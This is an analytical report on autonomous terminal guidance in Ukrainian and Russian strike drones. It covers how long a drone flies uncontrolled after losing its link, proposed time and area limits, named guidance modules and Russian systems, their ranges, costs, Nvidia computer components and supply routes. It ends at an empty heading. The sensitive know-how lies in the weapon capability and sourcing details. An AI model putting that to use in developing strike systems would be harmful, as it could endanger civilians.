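The operator can no longer abort once the link fails for good. The time from then until impact, in seconds, is 3.6 × remaining distance in metres ÷ speed in km/h. The table applies this to a drone flying at 100 km/h. The last two columns show how far a truck at 40 km/h and a person walking at 5 km/h could travel in that time.

| Distance left | Time without control | Truck travels | Person walks |
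|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 18 seconds | 200 m | 25 m |
| 2 km | 72 seconds | 800 m | 100 m |
| 30 km | 18 minutes | 12 km | 1.5 km |

In 18 seconds, a civilian car can pull up beside a military truck, or a soldier can drop his rifle and raise his hands. A pilot who noticed could turn the drone away until perhaps the last second or two if the link were working. In 72 seconds, the truck can drive into a village, or medics can reach a wounded man next to the truck. In 18 minutes, a convoy can leave a lay-by and a bus park in its place, or a family can return to a house that soldiers have just left.

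What a drone does by default after losing its link affects which changes on the ground matter. A drone locked onto a truck follows it into a village and hits it there, where the strike may endanger civilians. A drone on a programmed route hits the lay-by where a convoy had stopped, even if the convoy has left. A drone searching for targets may mistake a bus for a truck. The laws of war can require an attacker to call off an attack when circumstances change, but nobody can do so once the link is lost.

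Armies have long used weapons they cannot call back. An artillery shell fired at a target 20 kilometres away flies for roughly a minute and cannot follow a target that moves, so being unable to call a drone back for 18 or even 72 seconds is not new. Eighteen minutes is closer to the flight time of a cruise missile, which armies mostly use against buildings and other fixed targets. A flight that long is harder to justify against a vehicle, unless somebody can still check what the drone is about to hit.

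Many intervals will be shorter than those in the table. If a portable jammer cuts the link 200 to 300 metres from the target, the drone flies alone for 7 to 11 seconds. But if the pilot locks on from 2 kilometres away and the link fails immediately, nobody can stop the drone for 72 seconds, compared with 11 seconds after a lock at 300 metres.

Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian manufacturer Frontline Robotics said that autonomous functions also let one operator control more drones at once, 24 Kanal reports. With a working link, an operator with several drones diving at the same time could abort any of them, but may not notice in time that one should be aborted.

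### Limits that would make authority expire

Developers could put a time limit on the pilot's permission to attack. The drone would start a timer whenever it lost contact and break off if the time ran out before impact. With a 20-second limit, a drone at 100 km/h could still cover about 550 metres. That would be enough to beat a portable jammer or survive the loss of signal at the bottom of a dive, but not if a stronger jammer cut the link a kilometre away. A shorter limit therefore gives the defender more protection. A timer needs no navigation and almost no computing power. The main objection is the number of attacks it would waste.

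An area limit would confine the attack to a box on the map, so a drone would break off if its target drove out of the box into a village. Many civilian drones already have such boundaries, known as geofences. But a geofence depends on knowing the drone's position, and an FPV without satellite navigation would struggle to enforce one. Longer-range drones that match the ground below to stored images could enforce one more easily. The limit is also more important for these drones because they can fly alone for longer.

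A drone could also disarm itself when its tracker loses the target, instead of locking onto something similar nearby. This requires a fuse that the software can make safe, because a simple contact fuse may still go off when the drone hits the ground. It also requires the software to detect the loss. If the lock shifts from a truck to the car beside it and the image match stays good, the drone remains armed.

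The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines set similar limits for naval weapons. It prohibits drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed. Governments whose mines did not yet meet this standard had to convert them as soon as possible. The convention does not cover drones, but it is a precedent for requiring a weapon to become harmless once its user has lost control of it.

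Current American policy contains a looser version of the same idea. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 directive and dropped its sentence about lost communications. It requires weapons to complete an attack within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If they cannot, they must end the attack or get further input from the operator. A drone with no link cannot get that input, so it would have to end the attack. The directive sets no maximum time or distance, though, and it applies only to the US military. It may also change, since CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days.

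No Ukrainian or Russian terminal-guidance system in the field is publicly known to have a time limit, an enforced area limit or a warhead that disarms when the lock fails. Manufacturers keep their software secret, so some systems may have one of these. The nearest published equivalent is the designated map square where, according to the Ukrainian defence ministry's June 2026 account, Ukraine's longer-range drones begin their search. The ministry did not say whether a drone breaks off if its target leaves the square. An electric drone's battery limits its flight time, but when it runs out, the drone may come down with its warhead still armed.

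## Which systems has Ukraine fielded, and how many?

Ukrainian forces either fit small terminal guidance modules to ordinary FPV drones or fly complete drones that a manufacturer designed around its own guidance software. Most of the published numbers are for modules. TFL-1, a module from The Fourth Law, has the most detailed public record, though most of the details come from the company.

### TFL-1

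Azhnyuk founded The Fourth Law in 2023. According to CSIS, the company's module fits where the front camera normally sits on a 7- or 10-inch FPV drone. The pilot still does everything up to marking the target.

UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* lists three colour-coded modes for TFL-1. In green mode, the pilot stays in control and tracks the target manually. In red mode, the software takes over, which matches the colour change WhoWhatWhy's reporter saw on the training field. Blue mode adds a neural network tuned for armoured vehicles, which probably helps the module keep its lock on them.

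A separate cruise function can keep the drone on course through jamming between the pilot and the target until the pilot regains control, according to a profile of the company by Ukraine's Arms Monitor. VGI-9, the rival module that CSIS examined, has a similar function. The pilot switches it on when interference begins, and it holds the drone's altitude, speed and direction. A drone flying at 80 km/h would cross a jammed area 600 metres wide in 27 seconds. The pilot must then regain both video and control to mark a target, because cruise control does not aim at anything.

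Sources differ on how far TFL-1 can guide a drone by itself. UAS Vision gives 400 to 500 metres. The company's press service gave 500 metres in 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drone Maker TFL Secures Funding from EU, US, and Canadian Investors*. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives 500 to 1,000 metres for the company's own drone, the Lupynis-10. DroneXL (2026) reported in July that a pilot could mark a target from up to 1,000 metres away with the Kolibri 10 Advance, an FPV drone from the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Industries that carries the module. The longer distances may reflect software updates and better cameras, or they may apply only in good conditions. At 80 km/h, a drone covers 400 metres in 18 seconds and 1,000 metres in 45.

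The Kolibri can reportedly strike a vehicle moving at 80 km/h, which is also the top speed of the Lupynis-10. If the Kolibri is no faster, it could hit a vehicle at that speed that was approaching it or crossing its path, but could not catch one driving directly away.

Ukraine's defence ministry has certified TFL-1, and RBC-Ukraine reported in late 2025 that around 20 brigades were using it. The module works only with Ukrainian systems, so Russian crews cannot fit captured modules to their own drones. Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, who commands the 58th Motorised Infantry Brigade, says his pilots have flown with it since March 2025. Ukrainska Pravda published his endorsement, which contains no figures, alongside news of the developer's fundraising in *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025).

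It is hard to estimate the number of drones from the number of brigades. The 412th Nemesis Brigade, for example, bought 100 modules after early trials. OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw, estimates that a brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month, so 100 modules would last less than a month if a typical brigade put one on every drone.

### What TFL-1 costs

CSIS and RBC-Ukraine put the module's price at $50 to $100, and DroneXL at around $70. Azhnyuk says it adds roughly 10% to the price of a drone, but the company has also given a range of 10 to 20%.

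The higher figures fit published prices better. When the Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy began selling its Vyriy-10 drone with TFL-1 in September 2025, the complete drone cost 18,500 hryvnias, or about $448. If the module accounted for $70 of that, it added about 19% to the price of the rest of the drone. To add only 10%, it would have to cost about $41, less than any published price. However, the module includes a camera, so if a manufacturer no longer has to buy one separately, its costs would rise by less than the module's full price.

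The TFL-1 guidance module is cheap compared with a thermal camera for night use. Ukraine's Arms Monitor lists the Lupynis-10 with TFL-1 at 20,500 hryvnias, about $480. A version with a thermal camera costs 48,000 hryvnias, according to razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*. The difference, about $640 at the same exchange rate, is several times the price of the guidance module.

### NORDA Dynamics' Underdog

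Underdog, another module for FPV drones, comes from NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company that the physicist Nazar Bigun co-founded in 2024. Bigun had previously run a volunteer group that built 200 FPV drones a month. He turned to guidance after pilots told him that jammers and other defences were stopping more of their drones, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). Military officials told Reuters in 2024 that drones with NORDA's software were flying explosives towards Russian targets, according to Nover's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*.

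The pilot's job is the same as with TFL-1. NORDA calls its lock-on function "pixel lock". Early modules could fly the last 400 metres. By summer 2025, the fifth version of the software had extended this to 2,000 metres, or 90 seconds of flight at 80 km/h.

A New York Times reporter watched a test pilot in western Ukraine follow an SUV along farm tracks with an unarmed drone. With the SUV less than a mile away, the pilot placed the cursor over it, selected pixel lock and took his hands off the controller. The drone dived from about 65 metres and had almost reached the windscreen when he took back control and turned it away. For the next half hour, the driver could not evade the drone once it had locked on.

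This is good evidence that the software can follow a moving vehicle, because an outsider saw it happen repeatedly. But the conditions were easy, since the SUV was driving slowly in daylight, with no other vehicles to confuse the tracker and no trees or power lines in the way. The pilot also had a working link throughout.

Locking onto a target 2,000 metres away also requires a narrow-angle lens or a high-resolution camera, because a car at that distance would be less than one pixel long in the image from a low-resolution wide-angle camera.

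### Bumblebee

Bumblebee is a small quadcopter from Swift Beat, an American company with a large presence in Ukraine. Swift Beat belongs to an Estonian company whose sole beneficiary is former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to UAS Vision's *Ukraine and Eric Schmidt’s Swift Beat to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems*.

The New York Times describes a Bumblebee attack on a warehouse in Borysivka, an occupied village near the Russian border, where Ukrainian forces believed a Russian drone team had moved in. Russian jammers had stopped two attempts with ordinary FPV drones. A pilot from Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade then flew a Bumblebee high over the village and pointed one of its two cameras at the building. His navigator checked the picture against a digital map and agreed it was the right building. When the pilot flipped a switch, the drone began its descent. It lost contact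 with the crew on the way down but kept adjusting its heading and speed, and it exploded against an outside wall. A second drone filmed the impact. It is unclear whether anyone was hurt.

This report is better evidence that a drone can finish an attack without its link than Ukrainian activists' early videos, because it specifies that the connection failed during the descent. The target was a warehouse, so the report does not show that a Bumblebee can follow a moving target without its link.

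The Khartiia Brigade also said in March 2026 that the Bumblebee's software can match a target against a stored collection, lock on to it and guide the drone to impact. LB.ua reported this in its introduction to an October 2026 interview with Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of The Fourth Law. LB.ua adds that the drone can work with or without a pilot, which could mean only that it finishes its approach alone, as it did in Borysivka, or that it can also do more of the mission without a person.

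### Hornet

The Hornet is larger and flies much further. UNITED24 Media, citing the German newspaper BILD, reports that Swift Beat developed it. An unnamed source told BILD that it can carry a warhead of about 5 kilograms up to 100 kilometres and costs less than €5,000. TechRadar gives a similar price, $5,000, but a one-way range of 200 kilometres.

A Hornet costs about $5,000, as much as 11 Vyriy-10 drones with TFL-1. Its warhead is only slightly heavier than a Lupynis-10's 4-kilogram payload, so most of the extra money pays for range. The operator still chooses the target through the Starlink connection, which can drop during the final dive.

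### Kits from abroad

Foreign companies also supply guidance for drones that Ukraine already has. The largest known order is for 33,000 kits from Auterion, which has offices in Virginia and Munich. The Pentagon is paying for them, according to a Financial Times report cited in Euromaidan Press' *FT: 33,000 AI strike kits will help Ukraine target Russia's drones*. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, said that humans would always select the targets.

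Kohanets explains in *New AI-Guided Drone System Helps Ukraine Bypass Russian Jamming* that such kits do much the same job as TFL-1 and Underdog. Kohanets also reports that DoD Solution, a Lviv company unconnected to the American defence department, has fitted automatic guidance to Ukrainian drones. The company says its software suits medium-range attack drones. With so many suppliers, figures from one or two of them cannot give a national total.

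### How many drones have guidance?

The published figures count different things, including purchases, plans, deliveries and flights.

| Figure | Period | What it counts | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 AI-enhanced drones | 2024 | Drones that Ukraine began buying | CSIS |
| At least half of all drones bought | 2025 | An estimate of what the military wanted | Kateryna Bondar, in Breaking Defense |
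| More than 1,000 Bumblebee flights | By spring 2025 | Combat flights | The manufacturer, via The New York Times |
| 33,000 Auterion kits | 2025 | Kits that the Pentagon is paying for | Financial Times, via Euromaidan Press |
| More than 50,000 Underdog modules | By end of 2025 | Modules supplied to frontline units | The New York Times |
| Tens of thousands of drones with TFL modules per month | July 2026 | Drones leaving assembly lines | The Defender, via DroneXL |

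The 2024 figure of 10,000 AI-enhanced drones is a minimum. Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told Breaking Defense that it included only drones that definitely used AI guidance and that the real number might be much higher. The 10,000 made up about 0.5% of a total of nearly 2 million drones, which CSIS describes in one place as built and in another as contracted.

Her estimate for 2025 would have meant about a million guided drones. Supply was still far below that in mid-2025. After the airfield strikes that June, Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reported the Institute for the Study of War's finding that neither army was yet fielding AI drones at scale.

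Production grew in the second half of 2025. In September, Vyriy and The Fourth Law announced the mass production of drones with the TFL-1 module, according to a company press release reported in *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (Hubina, 2025). The module was to become standard on the Vyriy-10, one of the most widely used drones at the front. By December, NORDA alone had supplied at least 50,000 modules, compared with the 10,000 guided drones CSIS counted for all of 2024.

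The New York Times found at the end of 2025 that drones piloted all the way to the target were still far more common than those with autonomous guidance. DroneXL had written in October that last-mile targeting was already standard across Ukraine's FPV fleet, but the Times' conclusion is more credible because its reporter had spent 18 months visiting manufacturers, test ranges and frontline units. It also fits the deliveries of fibre-optic drones. The military received 374,000 of them through Ukraine's Defence Procurement Agency in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026), more than seven times NORDA's total.

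For 2026, the best available figure is The Defender's "tens of thousands" a month. Even 20,000 a month would be 240,000 a year, 24 times the number CSIS reported for 2024. Ukraine built more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024, or about 125,000 a month, so 20,000 would be 16% of that monthly output. The current share is harder to estimate because Ukraine now buys more drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026) reports that drone contracts in the first half of 2026 were worth twice as much as a year earlier, and that FPVs made up the largest part.

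The military probably still receives more fibre-optic drones than drones with autonomous guidance. In less than four months of 2026, it received over 92% as many fibre-optic drones as in all of 2025, or more than 86,000 a month. The Fourth Law's "tens of thousands" would have to be near the top of that range to match this rate, although other companies' modules would add to the guided total.

Azhnyuk predicted in September 2025 that most frontline drones would have similar autonomy within six to nine months. The available figures do not show that this happened. Guided drones had probably become a substantial minority of new FPVs by mid-2026, but their exact share is unknown.

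Two larger numbers are easy to misread. When Ukraine and Swift Beat signed a production agreement in July 2025, the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025) announced "hundreds of thousands of drones this year". That was a plan, and the agreement also covered drones for other jobs, such as interception and reconnaissance. The Fourth Law merged with the camera maker Odd Systems in December 2026. Компьютерное Обозрение's *The Fourth Law та Odd Systems об'єдналися в єдину компанію* reports the company's claim that its products are on hundreds of thousands of combat drones. That figure includes drones that carry one of its cameras but none of its other products.

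None of the supply figures measures how many attacks used the guidance. A drone with a module may crash on the way, or its pilot may fly it by hand all the way to the target. Only the Bumblebee figure is a count of flights, and it comes from a sales pamphlet. Pilots told The New York Times that they had since flown thousands more flights.

### Why separate modules spread

Ukraine's drone industry consists of many small manufacturers. According to OSW, 41 new aerospace companies registered in 2022, 183 in 2024, and 107 in the first four months of 2025. Few could afford to develop their own guidance software. A module spares them the work and lets a software company sell to many manufacturers without paying to build drones. The Fourth Law sells the hardware and licences its software, and more than a dozen manufacturers can fit TFL-1 to their drones.

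Fitting a module is fairly simple. CSIS describes most as smaller than a bar of soap. A manufacturer may have to add a small computer or replace an analogue camera with a digital one, but it can keep the same airframe. The module and the airframe can also be improved separately. NORDA raised the range of its Underdog module fivefold through successive updates, without designing a drone.

A module does not work on every type of drone, however. The Fourth Law developed TFL-1 for quadcopters because they were the most common attack drones, and Ukraine's Arms Monitor says the module cannot guide fixed-wing drones. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop or move sideways in the air, so it needs different flight-control software even if the tracker is the same.

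Ukraine's purchasing system makes guidance modules easier to obtain. The defence ministry has begun registering them as products with their own NATO catalogue codes, so the military can buy them separately from drones. These codes identify products for supply purposes and do not mean that NATO has tested how well they work in combat. Approved drones also appear on DOT-Chain and Brave1 Market, online marketplaces where units choose their own equipment. They can buy some of it with points earned for confirmed strikes. Crews that believe guidance will bring more hits have an extra reason to buy it, because those hits would earn them more points.

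The modules are also easier to adopt because they require little training. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas flying an FPV by hand used to require many hours of practice. A pilot flying by hand must constantly control the drone's height, tilt and direction, and hitting a moving vehicle is especially difficult. UAS Vision reports that new operators can learn TFL-1 in about 10 seconds, which can only refer to working the controls.

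These training times probably leave out much of what a pilot needs to know. CSIS's estimate draws partly on an interview with a Ukrainian military instructor, and elsewhere the study applies it specifically to the autonomous functions. TFL-1 does not fly the drone to the target area, find a target or decide whether to attack it, so someone who has learned only to use the lock still cannot carry out a mission. An experienced FPV pilot could start using a module within a day. A beginner would still have to learn to fly, but not to master the hardest part of the final approach.

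## Which systems has Russia fielded, and how well have they worked?

Russia first tried automatic lock-on in 2023, on an expensive attack drone, and had problems with it. It has since put simpler versions on much cheaper drones, in larger numbers. Russia.Post notes that little public information exists about Russia's military AI, so most of the evidence comes from video and wreckage. Russian video shows only the attacks that crews or channels chose to publish. Wreckage examined by Ukrainian specialists shows what a drone carried, but not how often drones of that type hit their targets.

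### The Lancet-3

The Lancet-3 is a loitering munition, an attack drone that can circle while its operator looks for a target. It carries about 3 kilograms of explosive up to 40 kilometres. Its maker, ZALA Aero, has ties to the arms manufacturer Kalashnikov.

Videos of a lock-on mode on the Lancet drone appeared in October 2023. Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone* describes a video of a strike near Toretsk on what looked like an RM-70 rocket launcher. The operator kept the target inside a large square until a green border and the words "target acquired" appeared. The crosshair then stayed on the target until impact. EurAsian Times' *Target Acquired! Russia’s Notorious Lancet Kamikaze Drone Can Now Hunt Targets* reported that the drone had identified and struck this launcher and a Czech-made howitzer without human intervention. The launcher video does not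 support that claim, because the operator framed the target before the software marked it.

The software may not have been steering. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t* points out that a box following a target on the screen may only be highlighting it for the operator.

The best evidence that the software did steer is footage of a failed attack, published in late January 2024. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last minute and hit a pile of debris, as it would if the tracker's lock had slipped from the target to the background. The institute also found that Lancets had hit some artillery and rocket launchers, but the footage did not show them going after camouflaged targets.

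In February 2024 the journalist David Hambling noticed that the box and the "target locked" message had been missing from Lancet videos for about two weeks. He concluded that ZALA had released the software too early and withdrawn it. Three drone specialists told Breaking Defense that this was probably right, though one of them, Alexander Kott, doubted that anyone could confirm it independently. Two weeks of selected video is a small sample, and ZALA could have removed the box from the display without switching off the guidance. But the debris-pile strike gave ZALA a good reason to withdraw the software.

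Lock-on later returned in some form. SOFX reports that newer Lancet displays show vehicle names instead of a general lock message. In CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a Lancet operator describes an aid called "Ira" that he can switch on for the final approach, even against fast armoured vehicles. CSIS traces the name to IRRA, software that ZALA uses on civilian drones to inspect energy sites and spot fires, and infers that Ira is the same software.

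The Lancet's current abilities are still disputed. ZALA has claimed hits on fast Ukrainian naval drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked as if a person was steering. In the attacks CSIS describes, a reconnaissance drone finds the target, people on the ground select it, and the ground station sends the target's coordinates and picture to the Lancet. The software may then help in the last seconds.

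### The Tyuvik

The Tyuvik is a compact version of the Shahed for use near the front. Its developers first showed it in June 2024 and announced serial production in mid-May 2025. Militarnyi's *Russia Develops Front-Line Mini-Shahed Drone Called Tyuvik* relays a description from the Russian Telegram channel AeroKot, which names the Stratim design bureau as the developer. The drone reportedly navigates by matching its camera's view to a stored map. Its developers say that once an operator picks a target, the drone can strike it without further help.

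The claims are plausible, since other drones already do both of these things, but they come from the developers and Russian channels, which are weaker evidence than a recovered drone. An announcement of serial production also does not show how many Tyuviks reached the front. Kalashnikov's chief executive similarly said in August 2026 that the company's Kub-10ME, which it says has an AI-supported homing seeker, would "soon appear on the frontline", according to Rozouvan, in *Kalashnikov's Kub-10ME loitering munition ‘soon to appear on frontline'*.

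### The V2U

Much more is known about the V2U, because Ukraine has recovered several. Khomenko's *New Russian Attack Drone Hunts Targets Without GPS or Human Control* dates its first use, in limited strikes on Sumy, to February 2025, and Russia used it more widely from May. It has a wingspan of about 1.2 metres and carries up to 3.5 kilograms. CSIS estimates the range at 40 to 60 kilometres, or over 100 with a petrol engine.

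In a new Russian AI-powered drone, Ukrainian military intelligence found a Chinese Leetop minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, and only one GPS module (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The Institute for the Study of War describes what appears to be the same drone, with a high-resolution camera, a laser rangefinder and a drive that holds more than 100 gigabytes. These parts suit a drone that navigates by comparing the ground with stored images. A single satellite receiver is easy to jam, so the designers probably did not depend on it.

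The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 also had modems for the mobile phone network. EurAsian Times reports that an operator could use this connection to fly the drone by video. By October and November, according to CSIS, recovered drones had no modem or other means of communication. If those drones were not missing parts, nobody could have steered them or called them off after launch, and Ukraine had no control link to jam.

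A drone without a radio can fly to a programmed point, so the missing modem does not show what the software did in the operator's place. CSIS reports that the V2U runs YOLOv5, a publicly available object-recognition network, and concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. Ukrainian intelligence said in 2025 that the drone could search for and select targets, but in its parts database the agency wrote more cautiously, "automatic targeting possible", as quoted by SMG Conferences.

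V2Us may also fly as a coordinated group. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist saw six drones with wings of different colours. CSIS suggests that each drone's camera could recognise the others by these markings, so that the group would need no radio, but says it cannot confirm this. At the time, Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 V2Us a day, in test groups of two to six.

### Lock-on for Shaheds

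In June 2025 Ukrainian specialists found a Jetson Orin computer in a Shahed-136 fitted with a camera. A simpler system, called "Seeker", has since appeared on the Geran, Russia's version of the Shahed. *Ukraine's AI drones hammer Russian supply lines* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that the operator picks out a truck or locomotive from about a kilometre away and locks the drone onto it. The drone can then keep tracking the target after losing contact with the operator, according to Shevchuk's *Russia is deploying new 'Geran-Siker' drones*. A Geran-2 flies at roughly 180 km/h, so it covers that last kilometre in about 20 seconds.

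In late July 2026 the same system appeared on the Gerbera, a smaller drone that costs about $10,000. This gives Russia a cheaper way to attack Ukrainian supply lines.

### The Molniya

The Molniya ("lightning") started as a volunteer project. Engineers built it from foam, plywood and commercial electronics in garage workshops, initially for about $300. Its use in combat was first reported in May 2024. The original flew 30 to 40 kilometres, and the twin-engined Molniya-2 can reach 80.

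Machine vision came later. According to an assessment relayed by UNITED24 Media, it was meant to keep the drone on target when it lost its radio link at low altitude. Once the operator has locked on, a simple tracker follows the object by its contrast and movement. CSIS found that, by spring 2026, every mass-produced version came with basic AI functions.

Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets. CSIS puts the price of a Lancet at around $50,000, so those 400 would have cost about $20 million. The Molniyas would have cost about $11 million even if all of them were the $5,000 version with better optics and a satellite link. Russia can therefore afford to launch many more Molniyas than Lancets, but without a count of hits, these figures don't measure how well either drone works.

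A different version appeared in the summer of 2026. After a Molniya struck a Ukrainian facility, Beskrestnov, the defence ministry adviser, said the wreck had no control antenna, only a camera and a computer. *Russia's Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports that Beskrestnov predicted navigation, target acquisition and attack would all become fully autonomous.

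*Kremlin Employing AI-Controlled Attack, Recce Drones Over Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reports that Beskrestnov also said on 3 July that Russia had begun using this version on a mass scale over Zaporizhzhia. The article warns that conventional drone detectors may not give early warning of these drones. Many detectors pick up the signals between a drone and its operator, and this version appears to have none.

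Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports that Ukrainian specialists found Jetson Orins in the guidance systems of such Molniyas. One computer was unencrypted, so they could read its stored terrain images and see which categories of object its software recognised. They say one of these drones killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July.

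There is strong evidence that Russia has built this version, but weaker evidence that it has used it on a mass scale. Militarnyi describes the flights between May and July as tests. BlackSeaNews' *Мини-компьютер Nvidia обнаружили в самонаводящихся российских дронах* reports that Ukrainian intelligence showed The New York Times two of the guidance systems. Beskrestnov may have seen reports of many more, but he gave no number.

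### Why the Jetson Orin matters

Nvidia's Jetson Orin is a small computer for robots, smart cameras and similar devices. Running a neural network consists mostly of simple calculations, and the Jetson's graphics processor can perform many of them at once. Nvidia says it sells the Jetson to students, developers and start-ups, not for military use.

iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* gives the price as $249, while DroneXL (2025) gives $1,500 to $2,000. Jetson Orin is a family of computers with very different amounts of processing power, so the two figures may refer to different models. Even the cheapest would nearly double the cost of a $300 Molniya.

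Ukrainian specialists have found or described these computers in several Russian weapons:

| Weapon | Computer | Reported job |
|---|---|---|
| V2U | Jetson Orin | Recognises objects and steers towards a target |
| Shahed-136 with a camera, June 2025 | Jetson Orin | Compares the camera picture with stored models of objects |
| Geran and Gerbera with Seeker | Raspberry Pi | Follows a target that the operator has locked |
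| Molniya with no control antenna, 2026 | Jetson Orin | Recognises certain categories of object |
| S-71M Monochrome, a missile launched from aircraft | Jetson Orin | Recognises targets while circling a search area |

The Raspberry Pi is a hobby computer with much less processing power than a Jetson, but it is enough for Seeker because following a marked object takes far less computation than recognising one. If Russia lost its supply of Jetsons, it would therefore probably have more trouble building drones that search for targets than drones that finish an attack on a target someone has marked.

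### How the Jetson reaches Russia

Nobody has publicly traced how the Jetsons in these weapons reached Russia. Nvidia says it does not sell them there but cannot control resale. BlackSeaNews reports that The New York Times noted a "Made in China" marking on the circuit board holding one of them. The marking does not show who sold the computer to Russia.

The wider electronics trade suggests a likely supply route. According to CSIS, direct exports of critical electronics from Western countries to Russia fell sharply after the 2022 sanctions, while shipments from China and Hong Kong rose. Other goods pass through intermediary countries. India had become Russia's second-largest supplier of restricted technology by 2024, and its exports included servers with $300 million worth of Nvidia chips. Those servers can train neural networks but are far too large for a drone to carry.

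UNITED24 Media reports that Ukrainian intelligence named the Russian company Khimevraziya and two Chinese companies, Shenzhen Hi-Link Electronic and Wavetel Technology, as key suppliers of V2U components. This does not establish that any of them supplied the Jetson.

Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* says the vast majority of the V2U's components, including its motor and speed controller, come from China. But CSIS attributes less than 9% of the AI-related components in Russian drones to Chinese companies, and about 57% of the processors to American ones. CSIS looked at many types of drone, counted only processors, memory and sensors, and sorted them by where the manufacturer is headquartered. An American company's chip can still be made in Asia and reach Russia through a Chinese dealer.

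Export controls work poorly against such small purchases. At 50 launches a day, the V2U programme would need about 1,500 Jetsons a month, costing about $375,000 at $249 each. A few resellers could buy that many without standing out in a worldwide consumer market. Russia is also unlikely to make its own equivalent soon. Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* says that Russian industry hopes to master 28-nanometre chips, a technology from 2011, by 2030.

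### How Russia's path compares with Ukraine's

Russia's large defence companies have not led the development of these systems. From 2021 Kronshtadt, a maker of large military drones, promoted AI-assisted control and drone swarms, but CSIS found no verifiable evidence that it had fielded such swarms. By August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. The Molniya began as a volunteer design. It spread because the government financed it after it had worked at the front, then put a company called Sudoplatov in charge of serial production.

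The Institute for the Study of War warned in June 2025 that the Kremlin's growing control over volunteer groups could slow innovation. It said an earlier production centre at the base of the Sudoplatov volunteer battalion had reportedly made cheap, ineffective drones that were vulnerable to jamming. The Molniya's later growth suggests that state control has not stopped Russia from adopting volunteers' designs, though it may have discouraged others.

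Russia's best-documented guidance systems come built into a few standard drones, while many Ukrainian developers sell theirs as separate modules. Russia's approach makes it easier to equip a whole production line at once.

Ukraine probably fields more guided drones than Russia. The Fourth Law's modules alone were going into tens of thousands of drones a month by July 2026, while Russia launched 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025. The comparison is rough because it sets production against launches ten months earlier and leaves out Russia's other guided drones. Most of the Ukrainian drones are short-range quadcopters, whereas a Molniya-2 can fly 80 kilometres.

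Russia may also be less restrained by law or ethics, though this is less clear. The CSIS paper *Defining Autonomy* says Russia develops the V2U "unburdened by the ethical or regulatory limits the West has", and some evidence supports this. Russian officials have argued for minimal international restrictions on autonomous weapons, and a draft Russian AI law from March 2026 exempts defence and security. CSIS also says Russia has continued to develop the V2U despite civilian casualties.

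But the exemption is weak evidence, because the European Union's AI Act also excludes military systems. craigssmith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, relays a New Scientist report that Ukraine had also tested quadcopters that searched for and attacked targets without supervision. Judging by the wreckage, Russia has deployed such drones more openly, but this could reflect military need as well as weaker scruples. A drone flying 60 kilometres behind the front without a satellite link has fewer ways to stay in contact with an operator.

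### The 2025 verdict and what has changed

On 2 June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that the battlefield AI revolution had not yet arrived. It said that neither army was using AI drones at scale and that both would need more time, testing and money to do so. It did not expect these drones to replace ordinary FPVs in the following months. This was a reasonable judgement at the time, because the Lancet's lock-on had failed publicly, Ukrainian developers were still struggling with moving targets, and the V2U was in testing.

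The institute's assessment of scale is now out of date. Ukrainian units had received tens of thousands of guidance modules by the end of 2025, and by spring 2026 Russia was fitting machine vision to every mass-produced Molniya. Russia has also removed the V2U's modem and put lock-on systems on its long-range drones. The institute's doubts about performance are harder to reassess because Russia has not published the number of launches and hits for any of these systems.

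## Do drones with terminal guidance hit more often?

Terminal guidance probably raises the share of drones that hit their targets, but the best-known claims, of a three- to fivefold rise, are very likely too high for a trained crew. Nobody has published a test in which the same crews attacked similar targets with and without terminal guidance. The available figures come from interviews, sales material and a few small counts, and rarely come with a definition of an attempt or a hit.

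### The published figures

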